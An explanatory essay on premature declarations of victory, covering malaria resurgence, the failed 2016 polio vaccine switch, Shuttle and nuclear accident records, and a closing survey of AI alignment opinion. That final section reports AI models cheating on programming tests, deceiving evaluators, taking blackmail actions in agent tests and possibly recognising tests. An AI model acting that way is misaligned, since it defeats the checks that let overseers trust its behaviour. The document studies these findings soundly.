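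| Ethiopia, 1974 | Donors stopped funding after a military coup | Yearly cases per 1,000 people rose from 1.1 in 1980 to 65.9 in 1989 |
| Zanzibar, 1980s | The American aid agency ended a project that people saw as a failure | On one island, infection rates rose from 23% in 1989 to over 60% in 1994 |

The review doesn't report how many of the 75 resurgences followed a premature declaration of victory, and it groups complacency with poor management. It also lists 17 cases in which people deliberately stopped control, but many of these were pilot projects that were planned to end. One such project, in Garki in northern Nigeria, brought the infection rate below 5%, but the rate returned to about 50% afterwards. The 91% figure is therefore evidence that malaria returns when control weakens for any reason, but it doesn't measure how often control weakened because people thought they had won.

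### Better uses for the money

A poor country may have good reasons to stop spending on a disease that has become rare. In western Kenya, spraying cost as much as the district's entire health budget, so continuing it would have meant ending everything else the budget paid for. Smith and colleagues describe how countries in the eradication programme spent heavily for years on finding their last few cases, which reduced illness little further. The same money could have paid for clinics that treated many diseases.

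Temporary control can be worthwhile too. Greenwood and colleagues discuss three studies in which young children received preventive drugs during the malaria season. The children had somewhat more malaria in the year after the drugs stopped, but the increase was far smaller than the earlier reduction.

These arguments are good as long as officials count the cases that a programme prevents as well as the few that remain. In 1963 Sri Lanka had 17 cases while running a national spraying programme, which made the spraying look absurdly expensive. Officials needed to weigh its cost against the number of cases there would be without it. A ministry may reasonably choose to build clinics instead even if it expects malaria to return, but it would be wrong to treat the 17 cases as evidence that malaria will stay that rare without spraying.

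Countries can also take a middle course by replacing blanket spraying with surveillance and keeping enough insecticide and staff to respond to an outbreak. Cohen and colleagues note that Taiwan avoided a resurgence even though it had a high potential for transmission and had relied on foreign donors. Thailand recovered, and *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman, 2012) lists it among the countries that had cut malaria substantially since the early 1990s by increasing and sustaining prevention.

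### Funding and cases in 2025 and 2026

WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* estimates that malaria caused 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. There were 273 million cases in 2023. Since 2015, cases per 1,000 people at risk have risen from 59 to 64, although the death rate has fallen slightly. Spending on malaria was $3.9 billion in 2024, 42% of WHO's target for 2025. The report puts the funding gap at $5.3 billion, about twice what it was in 2019.

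Those figures mostly predate the latest cuts. Total development aid fell 21% from 2024 to 2025. Bed-net and preventive-drug campaigns stayed mostly on schedule, but health services cancelled or postponed most of their planned malaria surveys, which will make a resurgence harder to spot. Drug resistance may also matter more than it did in the past. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports confirmed or suspected resistance to the main malaria drugs in at least eight African countries.

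Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund, a major funder of malaria control, expected the 2025 figures to be worse and warned of a "massive resurgence" (Sands (2025), in *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*). His job is to raise money for this work, and reports from individual countries have been mixed:

- Botswana's cases rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026).
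- Namibia confirmed 122,612 cases in the first eight months of 2026, according to Herriman (2026), in *Namibia reports 122,612 confirmed malaria cases in the first 8 months*.
- Burkina Faso's cases fell by 32% in 2025, to about 7.3 million, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026).
- Malawi's fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. Its programme manager gave much of the credit to new bed nets, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026).

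Cases fell by more than 3 million in Burkina Faso, far more than they rose in Botswana, so these reports do not show a general resurgence. WHO attributes the aid cuts to tight budgets and competing priorities in donor countries, and hardly anyone could think that a disease that kills 610,000 people a year was finished, so the cuts are not an example of declaring victory too early.

The mistake is more likely in countries at or near zero local cases. Most malaria-free countries have stayed that way. But Cabo Verde, which WHO certified malaria-free in January 2024, had 19 local cases that year, while a dengue epidemic was straining its surveillance. Iran had no local cases for three years, then about 6,000 between 2022 and 2024. WHO's initiative for countries close to elimination has had no funding since 2024.

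## The 2016 polio vaccine switch: when readiness criteria are set and not met

Malaria programmes in the 1960s decided when to stop spraying mainly by counting the remaining cases. Polio officials prepared more carefully before they withdrew part of the oral polio vaccine in 2016. They set conditions to meet first, but went ahead without meeting several of them. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), a review commissioned by the polio programme itself, concluded that the withdrawal had failed.

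### Why officials withdrew a working vaccine

Poliovirus has three types, and the oral vaccine contained live, weakened virus of all three. It was cheap and easy to give, and it protected the gut, where the virus multiplies, so vaccinated children were less likely to infect others. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of WHO and other agencies, began in 1988, and paralytic cases have since fallen by more than 99.9%.

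The weakened virus sometimes mutates back into a dangerous form. This can happen inside a vaccinated child and paralyse that child. Where few children are vaccinated, the virus can also pass from child to child until it spreads and paralyses as readily as wild polio. Health officials call this a vaccine-derived outbreak.

By 2015 the type 2 component of the vaccine was hard to justify. Nobody had found indigenous wild type 2 virus since 1999, and a global commission certified it eradicated in September 2015. Meanwhile, vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks paralysed 318 people in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016. The type 2 component could also weaken the protection that a child's first doses gave against the other two types (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025, *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*).

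Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories therefore replaced the three-type oral vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3. Polio specialists call this "the switch".

Children born afterwards would have no gut immunity to type 2. Countries were supposed to give them at least one dose of an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which prevents paralysis but is much less effective at stopping the virus from spreading. In Egypt, where over 95% of children received their routine vaccines, type 2 virus spread for about two years from 2020 but paralysed nobody.

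Health workers would still need live type 2 vaccine to stop an outbreak, but the vaccine could start new outbreaks if it reached too few children. The planners knew the first two or three years would be critical, while many children still had immunity from the old vaccine.

### Which conditions officials had met

GPEI's plan for 2013–2018 set two conditions for the switch. The commission had to confirm that wild type 2 was gone, and there could be no "persistent" vaccine-derived outbreak, meaning one in which the same genetic line of type 2 virus had spread for six months or more. If officials found a persistent outbreak between March and September 2015, they would postpone the switch until at least April 2017. The plan included no instructions for one found after September.

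The plan also listed prerequisites. Molodecky and Sutter compared them with the situation in April 2016 and judged these conditions unmet:

| Condition | Standard | Situation at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No persistent type 2 outbreak | None before the switch | Virus in Borno, Nigeria, reported on 28 April |
| Live type 2 vaccine for outbreaks | 750 million doses | 519 million doses, mostly still in bulk |
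| Ability to stop outbreaks | Response rules and an organisation able to follow them | Too little vaccine for the required campaigns |
| Surveillance | Targets for finding and testing paralysed children | Seven outbreaks that nobody had detected |
| Injected vaccine | At least one dose in every country using the oral vaccine | About half the doses needed |

Officials had met other conditions. They had enough of the two-type vaccine, countries had licensed it, and nearly all of them switched on time.

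Some of the failures in the table are easier to excuse than others. The laboratory results from Borno arrived in late April, after the switch had begun. Health workers had stopped every other known outbreak, and in the main text of their review Molodecky and Sutter call this condition "largely met". Molodecky and Sutter also supplied some of the standards, because the plan was often vague about them.

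The undetected outbreaks show how hard type 2 is to find. Only about one infection in 2,000 causes paralysis. If each infection carries that risk independently, the chance that an outbreak of *n* infections has paralysed nobody is:

(1 − 1/2000)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no cases is 61% after 1,000 infections, 37% after 2,000 and 8% after 5,000. A country with no cases may therefore still have the virus, which was not true of smallpox. Laboratories also test sewage, and can date an outbreak from changes in the virus's genes, as researchers did with methicillin-resistant bacteria. They traced type 2 virus found in Somalia in October 2017 back to September 2014, and a virus found in the Philippines in June 2019 back to March 2014.

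Officials had no such excuse for the shortage of injected vaccine, because they knew about it by 2015. At the time of the switch, they had secured 233 million doses and were 208 million short. They had called this vaccine a prerequisite but went ahead without enough of it. They sensibly gave priority to the countries that seemed most at risk, but these did not include Angola and Ghana, which later had 142 and 33 cases.

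Planners had also known about the smaller stockpile of live vaccine, because they had reduced the target themselves. They expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that. Their forecast was about right for outbreaks left over from the old vaccine, but they had assumed health workers would stop each one. Strict rules on handling type 2 virus had led manufacturers to stop making the vaccine in bulk, so GPEI could not quickly replace the doses it used.

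### An early success and a later failure

The first results looked good. Researchers analysed stool and sewage collected in 112 countries during the first 15 months and found that type 2 vaccine virus and its mutated descendants had disappeared rapidly from most places. Roland Sutter, who worked in WHO's polio department, announced the results in a post for the programme, writing that the switch had "achieved its desired goal" (Sutter, in *Study shows “the switch” was a success, but challenges remain*).

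The samples were good evidence that countries had stopped using the vaccine, since its virus disappears once children stop receiving the vaccine. They were much weaker evidence that health workers could control an outbreak once immunity had fallen. Sutter himself wrote in his post that outbreaks in the Horn of Africa, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Nigeria had been very difficult to stop, and warned that outbreaks become harder to stop the longer they last.

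Before the switch, vaccine-derived type 2 had paralysed fewer than 80 people a year in fewer than ten countries. In the first two years after it, only four countries had cases. The numbers then rose sharply. The years here run from May to April:

| Year after the switch | Type 2 cases | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| Third (2018–19) | 84 | 7 |
| Fourth (2019–20) | 544 | 21 |
| Fifth (2020–21) | Over 1,000 | 24 |
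| Sixth (2021–22) | 758 | 20 |
| Seventh (2022–23) | 601 | 20 |

Health workers used about 110 million doses of live type 2 vaccine in the third year and about the same in the fourth, although cases had risen more than sixfold. The stockpile was running low. By mid-2017 GPEI had already halved both the number of vaccination rounds it recommended for each outbreak and the target number of children. Research supported fewer rounds, but GPEI targeted fewer children mostly because vaccine was short.

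Delay also made the campaigns less effective. In *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread*, da Silva Candido, Dellicour and colleagues (2025) found that the edge of a large outbreak typically moved 2.3 km a day. At that speed, it moves about 200 km in three months and may leave the area that officials had planned to vaccinate. The paper also cites an estimate that outbreaks were 12% larger for each extra week before vaccination. If that compounds, a three-month delay is associated with an outbreak more than four times as large, although places that respond late may have other problems that also make outbreaks larger. In the fourth year, the vaccination campaign came more than three months after detection in 44% of cases.

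Some countries delayed because they were waiting for a new type 2 vaccine that was less likely to mutate, which became available in March 2021. Wassilak and colleagues report that by March 2025, poor campaigns with the older vaccine had started 51 outbreaks and campaigns with the new one had started 19.

### The 2024 evaluation

GPEI's managing committee commissioned a formal evaluation in August 2023, more than seven years after the switch. Sutter, by then a consultant, conducted it with Natalia Molodecky. In their final report in September 2024, they wrote that "the switch was a failure". They counted more than 3,300 children paralysed in 43 countries and over $1.8 billion spent on outbreak response.

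They describe this as a tenfold increase in cases. The total is about ten times the 318 cases before the switch, but it covers eight years instead of a little over six, so the yearly average rose about eightfold.

In the April draft of *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV)*, Molodecky and Sutter (2024) called the switch an "unqualified failure" and blamed the leaders' "inability or unwillingness" to see how serious the problem had become. The final version drops "unqualified" and "or unwillingness". The report's evidence supports the milder wording better, since it shows that leaders failed to act but contains little about their motives.

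The evaluators call themselves external to GPEI, but one of GPEI's partner agencies paid for the work, and Sutter was judging a policy he had publicly defended. His earlier defence makes his admission of failure more convincing, but it might also have inclined him to blame what happened after the switch more than the decision to make it, although the annex criticises that decision in detail.

### Defining failure beforehand

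According to Molodecky and Sutter, the plan had no definition of failure, no detailed risk analysis and no plan B, so leaders had no guidance on when to change course. Several senior posts at WHO and UNICEF also changed hands during the critical period. Expert committees usually met four times a year but did not spot the gaps in the plan. Nobody held a formal review in the third year, when there was still time to act before the virus became established in many countries.

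The planners had said they would not start the switch if any line of type 2 virus had been spreading for six months. They could have kept that limit afterwards and treated any longer outbreak as a sign of failure. The virus found in Somalia in October 2017, 18 months after the switch, had been spreading for about three years, so it would have exceeded the limit as soon as laboratories dated it. A limit based on cases would have given a warning much later, because even the 84 cases of the third year were only slightly above the old level.

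A definition of failure is useful only if people have also agreed what to do when it is met. In late 2017 GPEI could have ordered more type 2 vaccine, run larger campaigns or considered bringing back the old vaccine. Strict handling rules already made the last option difficult. Molodecky and Sutter argue that officials made the switch harder to reverse by applying those rules too early.

Conditions for going ahead also need a rule for what to do if they aren't met. In 2015, officials had a written requirement for the injected vaccine but no such rule for a supply shortage, so they could drop the requirement without formally changing the plan. AI developers' safety thresholds can have the same weakness.

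The switch meets most of the definition of premature victory. Early samples showed less type 2 virus, WHO announced success, and officials had evidence that several conditions were unmet. Effort also fell, though for mixed reasons. GPEI let production of live type 2 vaccine stop, and countries that had eliminated wild polio gave up preventive campaigns with the oral vaccine. Nigeria then became less able to respond to outbreaks. Pakistan and Afghanistan, which were still fighting wild polio, kept that ability and stopped their type 2 outbreaks in 2021. GPEI gave up some of its defences but never stopped fighting the outbreaks.

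### What the evaluators proposed

GPEI eventually has to withdraw the remaining oral vaccine too, because types 1 and 3 can also mutate. A mistake would do more damage with type 1, which paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects. Molodecky and Sutter proposed two triggers for withdrawal: the commission must confirm that all wild polio is gone, and there must be no persistent vaccine-derived outbreak of any type. GPEI should also show beforehand that it can end an outbreak within six months after it is classed as persistent.

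They added ten prerequisites covering vaccine supplies, immunity, routine vaccination and surveillance. GPEI should stockpile enough vaccine for the worst case and keep buying it for more than five years after the withdrawal. It should measure immunity in small high-risk areas as well as nationally, because national averages in 2016 concealed pockets of unprotected children.

Their proposals for planning deal more directly with what went wrong last time:

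- Ask critics of the plan to prepare an alternative.
- Define success and failure before starting, and decide what to do in case of failure.
- Review progress every three months and reach a final verdict after two years.
- Consider withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting where the risk is lowest.

The last proposal would let officials learn from early mistakes while other regions still had the vaccine, but travellers could carry vaccine virus from countries still using the vaccine to countries that had stopped.

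### Whether the switch itself was the mistake

Keeping the old vaccine would also have paralysed children. Molodecky and Sutter give an estimate that the three-type vaccine directly paralysed 200 to 400 people a year, not counting outbreaks. Sutter attributes 40% of such cases to type 2, or 80 to 160 a year. Adding the roughly 50 a year from outbreaks gives 130 to 210 a year, or about 1,000 to 1,700 over eight years.

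On that rough count, the switch led to two to three times as many paralysed children as keeping the vaccine would have. That is a bad result, but much less bad than the tenfold figure suggests. The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Outbreaks might have become more common even without the switch, because countries were running fewer preventive campaigns. But the 3,300 cases leave out children paralysed directly by the type 2 vaccine that health workers used against outbreaks.

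Molodecky and Sutter blame poor outbreak response most. Pakistan and Syria stopped their first outbreaks quickly with large campaigns that used both live and injected vaccine. The evaluators think people would now judge the switch very differently if Nigeria and the DRC had done the same. Most of the unmet conditions made matters worse but were not the main cause, and some probably mattered little. For example, the evaluators could trace at most one outbreak to old vaccine left in storage.

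This is a reasonable defence of the idea of withdrawing type 2, but a weaker defence of doing so in April 2016, because the ability to stop outbreaks was one of the prerequisites and the small stockpile limited how many children each campaign could reach. By the same rough count, waiting a year would have meant another 130 to 210 paralysed children. Whether the delay would have been worthwhile depends on how much officials could have fixed in that year. The vaccine shortages were probably easier to fix than weak health services in the DRC.

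### Polio in 2025 and 2026

Vaccine-derived polio has declined from its peak. A *2025 Aug 26 polio fact sheet* (2025) gives 463 cases of all types in 2024, and 129 in 2025 by late August, compared with 146 in the same period of 2024. Part-year figures are a poor guide to the final total, since the total for 2024 was more than three times its part-year count.

Africa's figures for 2026 are more encouraging. Detections there fell 33%, with 183 cases recorded, according to *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026). Five countries had ended their outbreaks by August, according to *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (WHO Regional Office for Africa, 2026).

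Wild type 1 polio remains in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024. Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases in 2026 by 24 October (Herriman, *Afghanistan reports 6 wild poliovius cases in past week*, 2026), and The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) put the worldwide total at 48. The target is to stop wild polio in these two countries in 2026 and vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks by 2028 (WHO, *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). With six new Afghan cases reported in one week of October, GPEI is unlikely to meet the first target.

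GPEI also has less money. Donor countries cut their contributions in early 2025, and Wassilak and colleagues report that GPEI has reduced its field staff in every country it supports. They warn that the cuts could reverse all the progress so far. The approved budget for 2026 was a reduced $786 million, according to GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025). Before these cuts, Molodecky and Sutter estimated that GPEI would need at least five years of maximal effort before it could safely withdraw the rest of the oral vaccine.

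## The Space Shuttle and nuclear power: when a record without accidents is taken as proof

A dangerous machine can run for years without an accident, just as poliovirus can infect thousands of people before it paralyses anyone. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, although the kind of seal that failed on Challenger had been damaged on several of them.

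### What a clean record rules out

The formula for polio outbreaks that paralyse nobody works here too. If each flight has a chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of *n* safe flights is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value not rejected is called the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. The table gives the exact values, rounded.

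| Flights without a disaster | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 24 | Above 12% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

Twenty-four safe flights therefore could not rule out an average of one disaster every ten flights. They also did little to distinguish between much lower rates. The Shuttle had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely if the true rate was 1 in 100, and an almost 100% chance if it was 1 in 100,000.

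Even these weak limits hold only if the trials are independent and conditions stay the same. Two reactors on the same coast are not independent if one tsunami can flood both. Safe flights in warm weather may be little evidence that a launch in the cold will be safe.

### Operational after four flights

When the Shuttle Columbia landed from its fourth mission on 4 July 1982, President Reagan announced that the fleet would be "fully operational" from the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives two reasons for the timing, neither related to the Shuttle's safety. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle was considered experimental. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for paying customers.

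NASA had tested the main parts separately and relied on calculations to show that they would work together. Unlike earlier American spacecraft, the Shuttle carried a crew on its first flight to orbit. NASA expected it to be so much safer than other spacecraft that the design had no crew escape system. By 1985 engineers needed an average of 67 days to prepare a returned Shuttle for its next flight, instead of the planned ten working days. The programme flew nine missions that year, more than in any previous year. It had begun to carry politicians, and Challenger's crew included a schoolteacher.

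### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the Shuttle. Morton Thiokol built each one in segments and sealed every joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. Nobody expected hot gas to touch the rings. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces how managers came to accept it when it did.

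A 1977 test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected them to close. NASA engineer Leon Ray reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring, but NASA did not discuss the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 NASA formally accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first failed, so the loss of a single ring could kill the crew. Many managers continued to treat the second ring as a backup.

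After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, and NASA kept flying on that basis. The calculation was better than pointing to past flights because it gave a limit that later flights could test. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in one booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, more than the limit, and never sealed. Only the second ring held the gas in.

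After an O-ring seal in a Shuttle booster failed, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, issued a launch constraint, a formal notice that the problem had to be dealt with before the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He said the ring had been faulty from the start and that a leak check at higher air pressure would catch the next one. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. In the first nine flights, inspectors had found damage in only one joint between segments. After NASA raised the pressure for those joints, they found damage on more than half of flights. Five days before Challenger's launch, staff mistakenly recorded the seal problem as closed.

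The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains, people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. NASA and Thiokol were still working on the seals. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and the next month the company set up a team to redesign the seals, though it was short of staff and support. But managers had given up the original requirement that the rings come back undamaged, despite evidence against doing so.

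### The coldest launch

On the morning of Challenger's last launch, the joints were at about 31°F (−1°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). On the evening before, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had damaged seals and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. They had left out the flights without damage. The Presidential Commission put them back in:

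| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

These figures cover the joints between segments, and the result for one of the 20 warmer flights is uncertain because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coolest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cooler and warmer flights was chosen after seeing the results. But Thiokol also had a laboratory test from 1985 that suggested the rings sealed less well in the cold. When engineers squeezed a ring and then released it, as happens when a joint opens, the ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten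 minutes.

None of the 24 flights had tested the seals anywhere near freezing, so the 12% bound does not apply to a launch at 31°F. The trend in the damage gave good reason to expect a higher risk.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

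These figures could be checked against past flights. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early design faults and thought that careful work might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Because the Shuttle had two boosters, the risk of a booster failure on each flight would be double the rate for a single rocket. NASA officials objected that the count came from rockets without crews, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

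Engineers also disagreed with one another. They put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300 (NASA's engineers), 1 in 10,000 (the manufacturer's engineers), and 1 or 2 in 100 (an independent consultant). Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68, so the pessimistic estimates were much closer.

Feynman also showed that a clean record can depend on what people count as a failure. American aviation regulators treated a cracked turbine blade as a failed blade. When cracks appeared in the Shuttle's engines, NASA counted only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Similarly, when gas burned the seals to a third of the depth at which one had failed in an experiment, managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which shows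 that the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

His argument suggests that even a short record can provide plenty of data if damage that was never supposed to happen is counted as failure. Twenty-four flights included too few disasters to estimate a rate, but seven of them had damaged seals between segments.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the seals after Challenger, but managers later accepted a different kind of damage. The Shuttle's large fuel tank was coated in insulating foam, which the design rules did not allow to shed debris. The foam shed debris from the first flight, after which technicians replaced more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographs of foam loss from 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

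In December 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off the Shuttle Atlantis and exposed its skin to the heat of re-entry. Atlantis landed safely, but the missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later said that the heat might have burned through without it.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off a ramp near the front of the tank. At the review before the next flight, a manager argued on a slide that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Taken at face value, that record would rule out only a risk above about 2.6% per flight. But the board later counted only six of those flights that had lost foam from the ramp, including two that NASA had missed. Six such losses without a disaster rule out only a chance above 39% that the next one destroys the vehicle.

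NASA's safety office also put the chance that foam would stay on the ramp at 99%. Its calculation left out three known losses, counted flights without pictures as having no losses, and included a second ramp that had never been seen to lose foam. The board estimated that foam came off on about 10% of flights, ten times the 1% implied by the safety office's figure. NASA told engineers to find the cause but flew two more missions before their answer was due. On the second, foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch on 16 January 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

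The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes, along with tight budgets, schedule pressure and poor communication. Managers had tried several fixes for the foam problem over the years, but they kept flying when the fixes did not work.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear plants have a much longer record than the Shuttle did. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that October. It wrote that the belief that nuclear plants were sufficiently safe "grew into a conviction" after years in which they had not visibly hurt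 any member of the public. The commission thought this explained why people had not taken steps that could have prevented the accident.

One missed warning came from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open there, and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. They closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, and the plant came through safely largely because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and producing little heat. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same event at full power could have damaged the fuel, but the company did not pass clear instructions to other plants before the accident.

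At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in March 2011 sent a tsunami over the plant's defences. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2015 report on the accident, its director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that a major factor was a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*. Plant operators accepted the assumption and regulators did not challenge it, according to Dalton (2015), in *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was 'Simply Unthinkable', Says IAEA Fukushima Report*. Yet in 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far above what the plant could withstand, and had not raised the defences.

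The 3/*n* rule shows why decades of safe operation could not support such confidence. If a country runs 50 reactors for 30 years without a serious accident, those 1,500 reactor-years rule out only accident rates above 1 in 500 a year for each reactor. At that rate, the 50 reactors would still have a serious accident about once a decade. The evidence on tsunamis is weaker still, because reactors on one stretch of coast face the same waves, so 30 years of operation provides only 30 years of evidence, however many reactors operate there. If a dangerous tsunami comes once in 1,000 years on average, a plant with no defence against it has a 96% chance of avoiding one for 40 years.

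### Easy conditions and long records

A good record may owe more to easy conditions than to the safeguard. In any one trial:

chance of harm = chance of a dangerous situation × chance that the safeguard then fails

A record without accidents can only limit the product of two rates, how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the safeguard then fails. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 100 trials and the safeguard fails half the time. The chance of harm is 0.5% per trial, so 100 trials have a 61% chance of passing without harm. If the dangerous situation later arises in every trial, harm follows in half of them, even though the safeguard is no worse than before. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, similarly attributes the low current risk from one developer's models mainly to their limited capabilities.

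Still, a long record is evidence when conditions stay the same, and commercial aviation is the best example. If a type of airliner makes three million flights without a fatal crash, the rule excludes fatal crash rates above one in a million flights. Those flights include storms, engine failures and tired pilots, so they test the safeguards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted this with spaceflight. People built over a million aircraft in the first 50 years of aviation and flew most of them repeatedly, while there had been only about 4,500 orbital launch attempts by 2003. Aircraft designers also raised speeds gradually, whereas a rocket needs nearly all its performance on its first flight.

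Even in aviation, a design change can make part of the record irrelevant. Boeing's 737 had flown for half a century when a new version, the 737 MAX, crashed twice in less than five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. New flight-control software had pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

The Shuttle programme's software checks are an example of how to treat a good record. Feynman thought they were of the highest quality. A separate group looked for faults in each new version, as a suspicious customer would, and everyone took an error at that stage very seriously. Unexpected errors had turned up only about six times. Some managers wanted to cut the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program could cause errors in another, and advised NASA to save money by requesting fewer changes instead.

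## Who says alignment is nearly solved, and who disagrees

NASA engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand, but anyone could check them against the record of earlier rockets. Alignment researchers also disagree widely, and they have no past AI takeovers to check their estimates against. They argue mostly about what the behaviour of today's models implies for later, more capable ones.

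People who say alignment is going well may mean any of four things:

1. Today's models behave well.
2. Today's methods will keep working as models become more capable.
3. The problem is solvable.
4. The problem is solved.

A researcher can think that today's models behave well and that alignment is solvable, yet deny that anyone has solved it. Even if today's methods keep working, developers will still have to apply them to every new model, much as a malaria programme has to keep spraying.

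| Researcher | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | November 2025 | Current models are mostly fine, but the hard problems have not arrived yet |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of FAR.AI and Redwood Research | December 2025 | Today's methods will probably be enough |
| Stuart Russell, AI professor | December 2025 | Safe AI is possible, but companies won't build it without regulation |
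| David Dalrymple, UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | January 2026 | Extinction is unlikely even if alignment makes no more progress |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic | January 2026 | The problem looks solvable but is not solved |
| Boaz Barak, computer scientist | March 2026 | Alignment is improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | April 2026 | Today's models already misbehave on hard tasks |
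| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | November 2026 | No single current approach is likely to control superintelligence |

None of the people who say alignment is nearly solved claims that the whole problem is solved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso comes closest. He quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a survey of opinion from early 2026. In his profile for MATS, a research training programme, he calls the alignment of current models "basically solved" but lists the risk from future models among the remaining problems.

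### Do today's models behave well?

In early 2025, Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was worried because models from several companies were cheating on programming tests or deceiving people in evaluations, and he wrote a memo to his colleagues about it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he admits that the memo "didn't age well". His main evidence is the automated audit, in which one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another and a third judges the result. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) behaved much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) behaved better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

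Leike was most impressed by how simple the fixes were. For example, in tests, some extra training data almost eliminated blackmail and similar actions by AI agents. But he added that it would be just as easy to train a malicious version of Claude.

A model might score well on an audit because it recognises the test. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. The final model recognised fewer tests and behaved better, so Leike concluded that test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement. He could not say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

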